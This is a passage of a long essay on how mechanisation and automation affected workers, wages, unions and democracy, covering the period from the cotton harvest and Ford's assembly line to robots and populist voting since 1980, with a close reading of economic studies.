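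Federal law also affected voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed the federal government to intervene in places that had kept Black citizens from registering. Marco Tabellini and co-authors compared counties with different exposure to the Act, using registration figures from 1956 to 1980, and found that it increased political participation among both Black and white southerners. White registration rose most where voters had elected Black members to county commissions, which suggests that many white people registered to oppose Black political power. Their opposition cannot have come only from a need for cotton pickers, since few of them owned plantations and machines had largely taken over the harvest.

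Alston and Ferrie's argument therefore works better for welfare than for civil rights. Welfare directly threatened planters' hold over their workers, and planters needed that hold less once they had machines. Segregation and the denial of the vote had wider support, and ending them took protest and federal force. Mechanisation may still have helped by making some powerful landowners less determined to resist. Migration also helped, because Black southerners who moved north could vote there, whether they had been displaced by a machine or offered a factory job.

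### What happened to the pickers

Politics had also helped to bring in the machines. In 1946 Congress doubled funds for agricultural research, and scientists used some of the money to adapt cotton plants, weedkillers and processing equipment to mechanical harvesting. Later, the government's Soil Bank programme paid farmers to take land out of cotton. In 1958 they withdrew 4.9 million acres, or 29 per cent of the area planted in 1956. Grove and Heinicke estimate that, after allowing for other causes, the amount of hand-picked cotton fell more than one and a half times as fast during the programme's four years as it did on average from 1949 to 1964.

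Farm owners received help with this change, but their workers received almost none. Petitions to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers failed. Grove and Heinicke quote Mae Bertha Carter, who remembered the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Many who stayed had few other jobs open to them, and the old cotton belt still had some of the country's deepest rural poverty at the end of the century. Those who went north often moved into segregated neighbourhoods with poor schools and too few jobs. Grove and Heinicke conclude that mechanisation probably improved Black Americans' position in the long term, but a picker who lost her income in 1955 did so ten years before the Voting Rights Act.

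## Mass production, unions and democracy in the twentieth century

In the 1950s, picking machines were taking over the cotton harvest in the American South and Michigan's car factories were mechanising quickly, but car workers there could still expect a pay rise every year. In the United States and western Europe, wages rose with output for about three decades after the Second World War. Incomes became more equal and democratic governments survived, although most Black southerners could not vote until 1965. Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Boix that automation and democracy coexisted unusually well in these years, but they disagree about whether workers gained mainly because of their own political strength or because of the kind of machines they worked with.

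### Ford's assembly line

At Ford's Highland Park factory near Detroit, one worker used to take about 20 minutes to assemble a flywheel magneto, the part that supplied the engine's spark. In 1913 the company split the job into 29 steps and gave each to a different worker, who added one part and pushed the flywheel along. The labour needed for each magneto fell to 13 minutes and later to five, according to *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*. That October Ford began using a rope and winch to pull chassis past 140 assemblers. The company divided the assembly of a Model T into 84 steps and, as *Ford Celebrates 100 Years of Moving Assembly Line* reports, cut the time from 12 hours to about 90 minutes.

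Mass production was only partly automation. Conveyors took over carrying, and electric machine tools did cutting and drilling that had needed skilled workers. Electricity also let a factory give each machine its own motor and arrange the machines in the order of the work, instead of crowding them around a central drive shaft. But the first saving in magneto assembly came from dividing the job among people.

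Each car now needed far less labour, but sales grew so fast that carmakers kept hiring. The Model T's price fell from $825 in 1908 to $260 in 1925, according to Ford's *The Moving Assembly Line and the Five-Dollar Workday* (2020). The work also changed. Boix reports that the proportion of common labourers in iron and steel halved between 1910 and 1931, while factories needed more people who could read instructions and install and repair machines. White-collar staff rose from about 15 per cent of manufacturing employees in 1920 to 23.5 per cent in 1950.

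Ford raised pay long before a union could force it to. Many workers disliked repeating one or two tasks at a fixed speed, and left for other carmakers. In 1914 the company responded with the five-dollar day, which more than doubled daily pay through a profit-sharing payment, and shortened shifts by an hour. Workers had bargaining power because they could quit, much as English labourers had after the Black Death. They lost it when jobs became scarce, and Ford's minimum daily pay fell from $7 at the end of 1929 to $4 by 1932.

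Boix also cites average annual pay in the American car industry, which rose from $802 in 1914 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent over those years, so if these figures are not adjusted for inflation, real pay rose by only about a sixth.

### Contracts that shared the gains

The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to form unions and required employers to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers chose. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in 1937. Congress excluded domestic workers and farm workers, including cotton pickers, from the act.

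Automation had little direct part in the Act, which followed an economic collapse, a wave of strikes in 1934 and large Democratic election victories. But mass production helped unions use their new rights. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied a few General Motors (GM) plants in Flint, Michigan, that made parts for much of the company's output. Production collapsed, and GM recognised the United Automobile Workers (UAW). A few thousand people could stop a giant company because its plants depended on one another. John Thelwall's idea that large workshops would strengthen workers fits Flint much better than it fits the weavers and Luddites.

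The UAW at first wanted a say in GM's production and investment decisions. It dropped that demand in the contracts of 1948 and 1950, as *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* recounts, and concentrated on pay and benefits. In return, GM promised that pay would rise with the cost of living and with productivity. The 1950 contract, which *Fortune* magazine called the "Treaty of Detroit", also included pensions and health insurance. Chrysler's workers struck for 100 days that year before reaching a settlement.

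The pay formula in the 1950 contract combined a cost-of-living clause with an "annual improvement factor". Suppose a worker earned $1.50 an hour and consumer prices rose by 4 per cent. The cost-of-living clause added 6 cents, which kept real pay level. The improvement factor added another 4 cents, for a new wage of $1.60 and a real rise of about 2.6 per cent. If output per hour also rose by 2.6 per cent, and car prices kept pace with other prices, labour's share of the company's income stayed the same. If output per hour rose faster, GM kept the difference. The union's newspaper, United Automobile Worker (1951), described the two clauses as opening "revolutionary new prospects" for bargaining. According to MotorCities, the union reopened the contract in 1953 and got the improvement factor raised to 5 cents.

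The formula protected a worker's pay but not the number of jobs. Dockers on the west coast negotiated over jobs as well. In 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the shipping employers. The union gave up rules that had required extra men and repeated handling of cargo. The employers paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of new methods, and paid for early retirement. A docker with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with $7,920.

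Shipping containers soon made much of the old work unnecessary, and the agreement let registered dockers share in the savings instead of resisting mechanization. By most accounts, though, employers saved far more than they paid. Casual workers had much less protection, and young people who might have become dockers had none.

Both contracts support the claim that bargaining power helps workers obtain part of the gains from machines, but not the larger claim that it changes the direction of technology. GM and the shipping companies kept the right to choose their equipment, and both unions in effect consented in exchange for a share of the gains.

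### How much did unions reduce inequality?

Union membership was highest when American incomes were most equal, but economists long could not examine the link closely because the official household survey did not ask about union membership until 1973. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, found this information in old opinion polls, combining more than 500 surveys, mostly by Gallup, that covered about 980,000 households from 1936 to 1986.

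Before the Second World War, 11 to 15 per cent of households had a union member. The share roughly doubled during the war and peaked in the early 1950s. Union households earned 10 to 20 per cent more than otherwise similar households, and the advantage was larger for less educated or non-white people. Many of these people joined when unions were strongest, so unions raised incomes most near the bottom of the income distribution.

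Farber and colleagues then estimated what the income distribution would have looked like if union households had earned only what similar non-union households did. The growth of unions explained just over a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient between 1936 and 1968. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out any effect on other workers, such as those whose employers raised pay to keep a union out, or too high if people who joined unions would have earned more anyway.

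A second test separates cause from effect better. The Wagner Act made it easier to organise unions, and in the Second World War the National War Labor Board encouraged unions at firms with defence contracts. Both policies affected some states more than others because of the industries already there. In the more affected states, union membership rose more and inequality fell more. Military production for the Korean War, which came without similar support for unions, had neither effect.

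These results are evidence against Boix's view that neither unions nor war can explain the levelling of incomes. They also suggest that war reduced inequality partly because the wartime government strengthened unions. But almost three-quarters of the fall in inequality is left to be explained by other causes, including the demand for semi-skilled workers that Boix emphasises.

### New kinds of work

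The task model predicts that wages can keep up with automation if enough new tasks appear. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work without relying on wages. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles for classifying the answers people write on census forms. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index to find the titles that were new in each decade, such as airplane designer in 1950 and wind turbine technician in 2010.

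"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in factory production. Until 1980, much new work appeared in middle-paid factory and office jobs. After that, it appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The timing fits Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, since ordinary workers could move into new jobs of about the same standing during the decades of shared growth.

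The 60 per cent figure is approximate, because the Census Bureau does not count the workers in each title. If a third of the titles in an occupation are new, the method assumes that a third of its workers do new work. In the full census of 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers, but the difference was smaller than the method assumes. A new title also does not always mean a new task. The index added "sommelier" in 2010, though people had served wine professionally long before. Many other additions, such as tattooer and hypnotherapist, reflect richer customers or changing tastes more than technology.

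Autor and colleagues also tested which inventions create new work. They compared the text of American patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and output. A patent that resembled the tasks counted as automation, such as an automatic mail-processing machine for mail handlers. A patent that resembled the output counted as augmentation, meaning that it made the workers' output better or more varied, such as a method for strengthening fingernails for nail technicians.

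New job titles appeared more often in occupations with many augmentation patents, but automation patents did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier as an instrumental variable, so it is unlikely that growing occupations simply attracted inventors.

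This partly answers Tyler Cowen's objection that machines also create new tasks, since the inventions that create them are mostly different from the ones that replace workers. However, the matching is sometimes loose. It counts a patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automating laundry work, though the coat made some of that work unnecessary rather than doing it.

### The telephone operators

New jobs can appear without helping the people who lost the old ones. In 1920 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the largest employer in the United States. Its operators, nearly all young white women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 the company installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network, and callers began to dial numbers themselves.

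Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

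Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual women between censuses, even when they married and changed their names. Ten years later, telephone operators whose city had changed to dialling were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere. Women who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have held.

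Younger women who came into the labour market later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall noticeably, and they moved into other jobs:

| Job | Change in share of working women aged 16–25 after dialling arrived |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 points |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |

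The number of jobs gained almost exactly matches the number of operators' jobs lost, but the new jobs were not all as good. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries at similar pay, while teenagers more often went into restaurants, where pay was lower. The estimates are also imprecise. A fall in total employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs is just within the usual margin of error, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out a 10 per cent rise or fall in wages.

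Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for newly available workers. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. Unions probably had little to do with the recovery, because company-run unions had replaced the operators' independent ones in the early 1920s. The case therefore weakens the claim that workers need power before new work will appear. But the lack of power hurt the existing operators, who received nothing like the dockers' guarantee.

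Automation could also lag well behind invention. Inventors had built mechanical telephone switches in the 1880s, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T did not begin its programme to install them until the late 1910s and took decades to finish. The cost of connecting calls by hand had risen steeply as the network grew, because every new subscriber added to the number of possible connections.

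### The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

Many Americans in the 1950s and early 1960s saw automation as a threat to jobs. Congress held hearings on the subject in 1955, when firms were installing automatic transfer machines and the first business computers. Unemployment reached nearly 7 per cent in 1961, and President Kennedy said the main domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation replaced men. In 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost everything with little labour. It called for the government to guarantee everyone an income.

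Congress set up a national commission that year, whose members included the UAW's president, Walter Reuther, and the head of IBM. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour had grown about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent in the decades before, but much of the increase came from farming. Outside farming, growth had risen only from about 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

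The commission blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. If output per hour rises by 3 per cent a year and the workforce by 1.5 per cent, the country must buy about 4.5 per cent more each year to keep the same share of people employed. Its purchases grew more slowly than that in the late 1950s. By 1966, after a large tax cut and with military spending rising, unemployment was below 4 per cent, which fits the commission's diagnosis. Its members did not think growth would protect everybody, so they also recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

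Some historians doubt that much of what companies called automation really was automation. In *Labor's End* (2021), Jason Resnikoff argues that employers applied the word to almost any change in production, including changes that made people work faster or tend more machines. If Resnikoff is right, these decades are weaker evidence that workers can prosper alongside fast automation, because some of the extra output came from harder work, which pay figures do not measure. Workers' dislike of Ford's assembly line in 1913 had already shown that a higher wage could be partly compensation for a worse job.

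David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is about the choice between two ways of automating machine tools, which cut metal parts. In the late 1940s engineers at General Electric built a system that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them. Industry mostly adopted numerical control instead, in which programmers away from the shop floor wrote the instructions. Noble attributed this largely to managers' wish to take control from machinists, and to Air Force money. The Air Force also had a technical reason to prefer numerical control, because it needed aircraft parts too complicated to cut by hand. Noble's case is good evidence for step three, that the powerful influence which machines a society develops, although it comes from the years when American unions were at their strongest.

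### Bargaining power or better machines?

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the postwar rise in wages in two ways that may conflict. Seabright, in the TLS, quotes their statement that "technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages". He points out that forty pages later they write that labour did well in the 1950s and 1960s because new technologies "created as many opportunities for workers as the ones they displaced". The second statement credits technology for gains that, according to the first, also required workers' power. Acemoglu also put technology first in his 2026 interview with Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, attributing wage growth between the 1940s and the 1970s mostly to new tasks and partly to automation.

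The two statements are compatible if unions and voters pushed firms towards technologies that created work, but there is little evidence that they did. The UAW gave up its claim to a say in investment, Ford introduced its assembly line before the car industry had strong unions, and the telephone operators' successors found new work without unions. Governments may have done more, for instance by paying for research and universities. Unions clearly affected pay, as Farber and colleagues found, but that effect concerns how firms and workers divided the gains rather than which technologies firms chose. Seabright therefore identifies a gap in the argument.

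Rising wages are easier to explain without unions or new tasks when growth is fast. Suppose output per worker grows by 2.5 per cent a year for 25 years, a total of 85 per cent, while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The average wage still rises by 54 per cent, so workers could have lost a sixth of their share and still felt that life was improving quickly. But fast growth cannot explain why incomes became more equal.

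Schooling helps to explain that. In 1910 fewer than one in ten young Americans finished high school, and by 1940 about half did. Schneider and Vipond describe the theory of a race between education and technology, in which the extra pay for skilled workers falls when schools produce them faster than employers' demand grows. This theory competes with the union explanation but only partly with a political one, because local voters and taxpayers paid for the schools.

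Restrictions on immigration are a less convincing explanation for the fall in American income inequality. Congress cut immigration sharply in 1921 and 1924, which could have raised the pay of less-skilled workers by making them scarcer. But incomes remained very unequal through the 1920s, and the large fall came only in the late 1930s and the 1940s, when unions grew and the country went to war.

### When capitalism and democracy coexisted

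Boix tests the wider claim with data on income per head, inequality and political systems around the world from 1900 to 2017. Democracy was more common in rich countries and in countries with fairly equal incomes, including some that were not very rich. Both patterns remained when he compared each country with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Inequality also did less harm to democracy in richer countries. Boix reasons that wealthy people there have less to fear from losing an election because taxes hurt them less, and that poorer voters moderate their demands in exchange for growth.

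These data cannot show that machines were responsible, because they include no measure of technology. Democracy could itself reduce inequality through taxes, schools and labour law. Boix had to estimate many of the early inequality figures by projecting later ones backwards, so the data are weakest for the decades when mass production began.

Those decades are a hard case for his theory. After the First World War, 28 countries, or 42 per cent of all sovereign states, had competitive elections and votes for all men. By 1940 only 13 did. Germany had a democratic constitution, strong unions and large firms that were copying American production methods. Its democracy still fell in the Depression, when about six million Germans were out of work. Hitler's government then destroyed the independent unions in 1933, so workers lost their bargaining power after democracy fell, the reverse of what step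 two predicts.

Boix observes that industry in most European countries was not very different in the late 1940s from the 1920s. This weakens a possible defense of his argument, which is that mass production had not yet spread far enough by 1930, when few Germans owned a car and Europe was much poorer than the United States. He attributes the peace of the later period partly to a pact in which workers moderated their demands and owners accepted democracy, and he thinks the growth that followed strengthened support for both.

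Sweden's unions and employers made such a bargain in 1938, and its democracy survived. Germany had similar factories but became a dictatorship, which favours Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on institutions over Boix's emphasis on technology. The comparison does not prove that the pacts were decisive, because Sweden had escaped Germany's military defeat and hyperinflation, and western Europe after 1945 had American aid, a shared fear of the Soviet Union and recent memories of fascism.

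## Computers, robots and the populist vote since 1980

The shared growth of the postwar decades did not last. Between 1979 and 2013, output per hour in the United States rose by 65 per cent, but hourly pay for four-fifths of the workforce rose by 8 per cent, according to estimates in *Political machinery*, by Frey, Berger and Chen (2018). The annual wages of the best-paid 1 per cent rose by 154 per cent.

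In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu traces the troubles of democratic governments to this divide. He argues that automation advanced faster than new tasks were created, and workers without a degree fell behind. In *The case for ‘working-class liberalism’*, a September 2026 essay for Prospect magazine, he writes that graduates gained income and status from computers and global markets, and became more influential in centre-left parties that had once relied on manual workers, such as Labour in Britain and the Democrats in the United States. In his account, these parties then paid less attention to jobs and inequality and more to questions of identity. Right-wing politicians turned working-class discontent against liberal democracy, while trust in institutions, support for democracy and turnout declined.

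Acemoglu's account gives machines a role only at the start, and even there alongside global integration. The parties' change of direction was partly a political choice, and their voters had begun to change much earlier. In *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (2022), Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty studied elections in 21 Western democracies and found that educated voters had moved gradually towards left-wing parties since the 1950s and 1960s, before industrial robots were common. Robots therefore did not start this shift, though automation may have made it more damaging.

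### Robots and wages

The International Federation of Robotics, which collects the statistics, defines an industrial robot as a machine that people can reprogram for different tasks and that works without an operator. A welding arm counts and a power loom does not. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its industries:

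exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers, food factories add 1 and other employers add none. A town with 30 per cent of its workers in carmaking and 10 per cent in food has an exposure of 3.1 (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 1). If only 2 per cent worked in carmaking and the food share stayed the same, its exposure would be 0.3.

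Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Before 1990, employment and wages in the most exposed commuting zones had followed the same trends as in the others, so their later decline did not simply continue an older one. Men, people without degrees and workers in routine manual jobs lost the most.

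These losses were serious in places such as Detroit but small nationally. The United States had about 1.7 robots per thousand workers in 2015. If each robot per thousand workers lowered average wages by 0.42 per cent, the total effect would have been about 0.7 per cent. That is tiny compared with the gap between 65 per cent growth in output per hour and 8 per cent growth in most people's pay. Acemoglu's diagnosis therefore depends on software and other machines having done similar damage.

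Tyler Cowen doubts that the damage was large. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he argued that labour's share of American income had fallen by only two percentage points, and asked in how many rich countries automation had reduced real wages overall since the Second World War. Acemoglu named none, but he pointed again to new tasks and replied that pay did fall for manual workers when robots took over their welding and painting in the 1990s and 2000s.

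The labour share matters less here than the dispute over it suggests. Frey and colleagues estimate that it fell by about six points from 64 per cent, three times the fall Cowen gives. Even with a fall that large, average pay should have risen by about half (1.65 × 58 ÷ 64 = 1.49). Most workers' pay rose far less, so most of the gap must come from growing inequality among workers and from differences between price indices. Crafts's distinction between consumption wages and product wages applies to modern America too. Automation could have hurt workers without degrees even if labour's total share had not fallen.

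Acemoglu and Restrepo studied this inequality in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age, sex and ethnicity, and estimated what share of each group's tasks machines had taken over. Groups that had specialised in routine work in fast-automating industries fell behind the others. Their losses account for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980. This is the best evidence that automation divided the workforce, but it concerns relative wages, and a group can fall behind while its own pay rises. One version of the measure treats a fall in an industry's labour share as a sign of automation, although weaker unions could cause the same fall.

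Other evidence on computers is more favourable. In *Book review*, an unfavourable review of *Power and Progress*, the economics blogger Noah Smith notes that the robot study also measured employers' investment in information technology and found that it had either no effect or a positive effect on jobs and wages. Smith credits the point to Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute's report *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) denied there was any evidence that automation leads to joblessness or inequality. A defender of Acemoglu can answer that a firm's computer budget pays both for software that replaces clerks and for tools that help engineers, so the two effects may cancel out. But that would still mean that computers as a whole had not reduced average wages.

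Results from Europe are mixed. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norway, compares its findings with earlier estimates that each robot eliminated about three jobs in the United States and two in German manufacturing, though German services added enough jobs to offset the loss. Across European regions, one estimate of the fall in employment is close to the American one, while *Does robotization affect job quality?* found no significant effect between 1995 and 2005. The German study, by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, found that fewer factory jobs opened up for young people. At the American telephone exchanges, by contrast, older operators had lost the most.

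Smith also questions Acemoglu's example of Japanese carmakers and their new tasks, because manufacturing wages in Japan have fallen since the early 1990s, while American ones stagnated. Japan's long slump may explain the fall in wages better than its robots do, in which case the example gives little support to either side. Smith's example of Chinese garment workers is stronger. Their pay soared while they used later versions of the machines that accompanied stagnant wages in Britain. They had no competitive elections or independent unions, so democracy cannot have secured their share of the gains.

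### Slow growth instead of fast machines

Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), rejects the idea that automation has been unusually fast. Employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and output per worker by 3 per cent, employment grows by 2 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and growth in output per worker to 2 per cent, employment shrinks by 1 per cent a year, even though machines are improving more slowly than before.

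Benanav argues that from the 1970s, as more countries built up industries, world markets for manufactured goods became crowded and investment slowed. Services could not grow fast enough to take over manufacturing's role. In his account, most of the workers affected took worse jobs rather than staying unemployed. In 1966, the American automation commission had similarly blamed unemployment on weak demand.

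The productivity figures support him. A rise of 65 per cent in 34 years is about 1.5 per cent a year, less than half the rate of the two decades after 1947. If machines had been replacing people at record speed, output per hour should have risen faster. In *The wrong prescription for liberal democracy's ills* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review of Acemoglu's book, Marc Levinson also considers weak productivity the underlying cause of liberal democracy's troubles.

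Acemoglu's idea of so-so automation partly answers Benanav, because machines that barely raise productivity can still displace people. Slow growth also cannot explain by itself why the highest earners did so well. But the robot studies do not refute Benanav, because they compare places within one economy, and a slowdown that affected every place equally would not show up in their results. He may be right that slow growth made jobs scarce across the country, and robots help to explain why they were scarcest in certain towns.

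### When young workers are scarce

Acemoglu has also found evidence that labour-saving technology can raise incomes. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, he, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared places with high and low birth rates. In American commuting zones with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940, wages grew by about 16 per cent more between 1960 and 2020. Across countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 27 per cent higher output per working-age adult by 2020, and total output did not fall.

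Their explanation is that employers who could not find enough young workers adopted machines instead. Countries with lower birth rates later had faster productivity growth, more high-tech exports and a larger share of patents in computing. Acemoglu and colleagues also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from the effect of having a smaller population. Soldiers who died were mostly young men, while civilians died at all ages. Each 1 per cent of the population that a country lost as soldiers was associated with about 9 per cent higher income per head in 1985. Civilian losses were associated with lower income, although that result is within the margin of error. The comparison covers only 31 countries, so other consequences of the war could easily have affected it.

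Smith sees a contradiction with the robot study, because automation lowers wages in one and raises them in the other. The task model is consistent with both results. In the invented example below, 100 workers start out doing 60 per cent of the tasks. Machines then take over a tenth of the workers' tasks and raise total output by 5 per cent.

| Case | Workers | Labour share | Total output | Wage |
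|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 60% | 10,000 | 60 |
| Machines displace ten workers, who need other work | 100 | 54% | 10,500 | 56.7 |
| Machines do the work of ten people who retired | 90 | 54% | 10,500 | 63 |

The machines are the same in the second and third rows, but pay is lower in the second and higher in the third. A shortage of workers would have raised the wage even without the machines, as it did after the Black Death, so the machines do not explain all of the increase. But they prevent the loss of workers from reducing output.

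Smith also doubts the evidence. The fifty-year result for countries is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for education, urbanisation and region together. The American result is more robust, but it shrinks by about half with all the controls. He suspects that talented people and high-value industries moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which also had low birth rates in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted wages for education, but census data don't cover every useful skill. They acknowledge that their evidence for the role of technology is indirect.

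If the finding holds, it supports Allen's view of invention over the political one. Employers turned to machines because young workers were scarce, much as cotton planters did after the Mississippi flood. The finding also points to a gap in research on robots and voting, which does not separate robots that replaced people from robots that filled vacancies, even though a town has less reason for anger when machines take over from retiring workers.

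### Would Clinton have won without the robots?

Frey and colleagues tested whether robots helped Donald Trump win in 2016. They measured exposure much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, using the growth in robots between 2011 and 2015. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

In a simple comparison, one more unit of exposure raised the Republican share by 2.0 percentage points. The estimate fell to 1.2 points after controls for education, ethnicity, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other differences, and to 0.5 when the comparison was limited to counties within the same state. The preferred estimate, 1.3 points, used each area's mix of industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable, since the politics of 2016 could not have influenced it. For a county with the average exposure of 0.82, this is about 1.1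 points, less than a fifth of the average Republican gain of 5.9 points.

A difference of 1.1 points can decide a close election. Frey and colleagues calculated how many votes Trump would have lost to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had risen less. Clinton would have won Michigan if the increase had been 10 per cent smaller. If it had been 95 per cent smaller, she would also have won Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with the within-state estimate of 0.5 points.

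| State | Trump's actual lead | Lead with 95% less exposure, preferred estimate | Lead with 95% less exposure, lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22% | −3.75% | −1.43% |
| Wisconsin | 0.76% | −0.26% | 0.34% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72% | −0.01% | 0.42% |
| Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton | 306–232 | 260–278 | 290–248 |

The finding that Clinton would have won in 2016 had there been fewer robots depends on an estimated lead of 0.01 per cent in Pennsylvania, or about 600 votes. Without that state, she would have had 258 electoral votes and lost. Under the lower estimate, only Michigan switches to her. The calculation therefore shows only that robots could have decided the election.

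It also assumes that nothing else would have changed. Without robots, some American car factories might have lost orders to foreign rivals and dismissed workers anyway. The method further assumes that robots had no influence in counties with no exposure, although news of factory closures reaches voters everywhere. A county's industries in 1980 could also affect its vote in 2016 in other ways. Trump hardly mentioned technology in his campaign, but he promised to bring back manufacturing jobs, which would have appealed to old industrial towns with or without robots. Finally, comparing only two elections cannot distinguish support for a populist from anger at the party in the White House.

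### Western Europe's radical right

In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016, using the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable. Districts more exposed to robots moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties.

District averages, however, combine people who gained from robots with people who lost. A person's current job is also a poor guide to how robots affected them, because someone who would once have built cars may now deliver meals. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came, given their age, sex, education and region. They weighted each job by how easily machines could do it, and multiplied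 the result by the country's pace of robot adoption that year.

Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than those at the 25th. Average support was only about 5 per cent, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work. In the north of France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. The method is better than comparing districts, but young men without degrees may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, so the result depends on how well the statistical controls account for those reasons.

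Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties and some sign of losses for the mainstream left, even though people whose jobs are at risk tend to want more redistribution. They suggest that tight budgets made promises of compensation less believable, and that centre-left parties had moved closer to their rivals on economic policy. This supports Acemoglu's account of the centre-left, but it is a plausible interpretation rather than a measured effect. Gonzalez-Rostani (2026), in *Elections, Right-wing Populism, and Political-economic Polarization*, reports that parties also make different appeals and build different coalitions in majoritarian and proportional electoral systems.

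### China and cultural conflict

Chinese imports are the main alternative to robots as an economic explanation for populist votes. David Autor and co-authors calculated in 2016 that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both this and the robot calculation could be correct. She lost each state by less than 1 per cent, so any factor that shifted the margins by about a point, even the weather or a candidate's travel plans, was enough to change the result.

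Timing and geography help to separate the effects of trade and automation. Imports from China grew fastest before the financial crisis of 2007–08, while robot use accelerated from the mid-2000s. Frey and colleagues found only limited overlap between the places that each affected. They controlled for Chinese imports up to 2011, but not for competition from Mexico, which mattered a great deal to the car towns with the most robots. PoliSciData's *Globalization and Automation Fuel Rise of Right-Wing Populism in Europe* summarises a study of 15 western European democracies, which found that trade and automation each increased support for far-right parties.

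Voters may not distinguish between job losses caused by automation and those caused by trade. In a 2014 American survey of people without work, 35 per cent named technology as a reason and 32 per cent named jobs going overseas. Anelli and colleagues cite research in which people preferred protection from imports even when technology had caused the job losses. Populist parties can therefore win votes from people harmed by automation by campaigning against trade.

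Other researchers think the populist vote is mainly about immigration, national identity or lost status. The result for individual voters holds after controlling for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. But automation may itself increase such feelings, in which case controlling for them understates its effect on the vote. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the cuts were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

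In *The declining middle*, Thomas Kurer followed routine workers over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland and concluded that their support for the populist right came more from fear of losing status than from actual hardship. This weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which lower pay produces the protest vote, but is compatible with one in which the vote comes from people who still have jobs and watch similar ones disappear. Piero Stanig, who co-wrote the European study, told PsyPost that choosing between economics and culture was "unproductive, and potentially misleading".

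### Votes are not the same as damage

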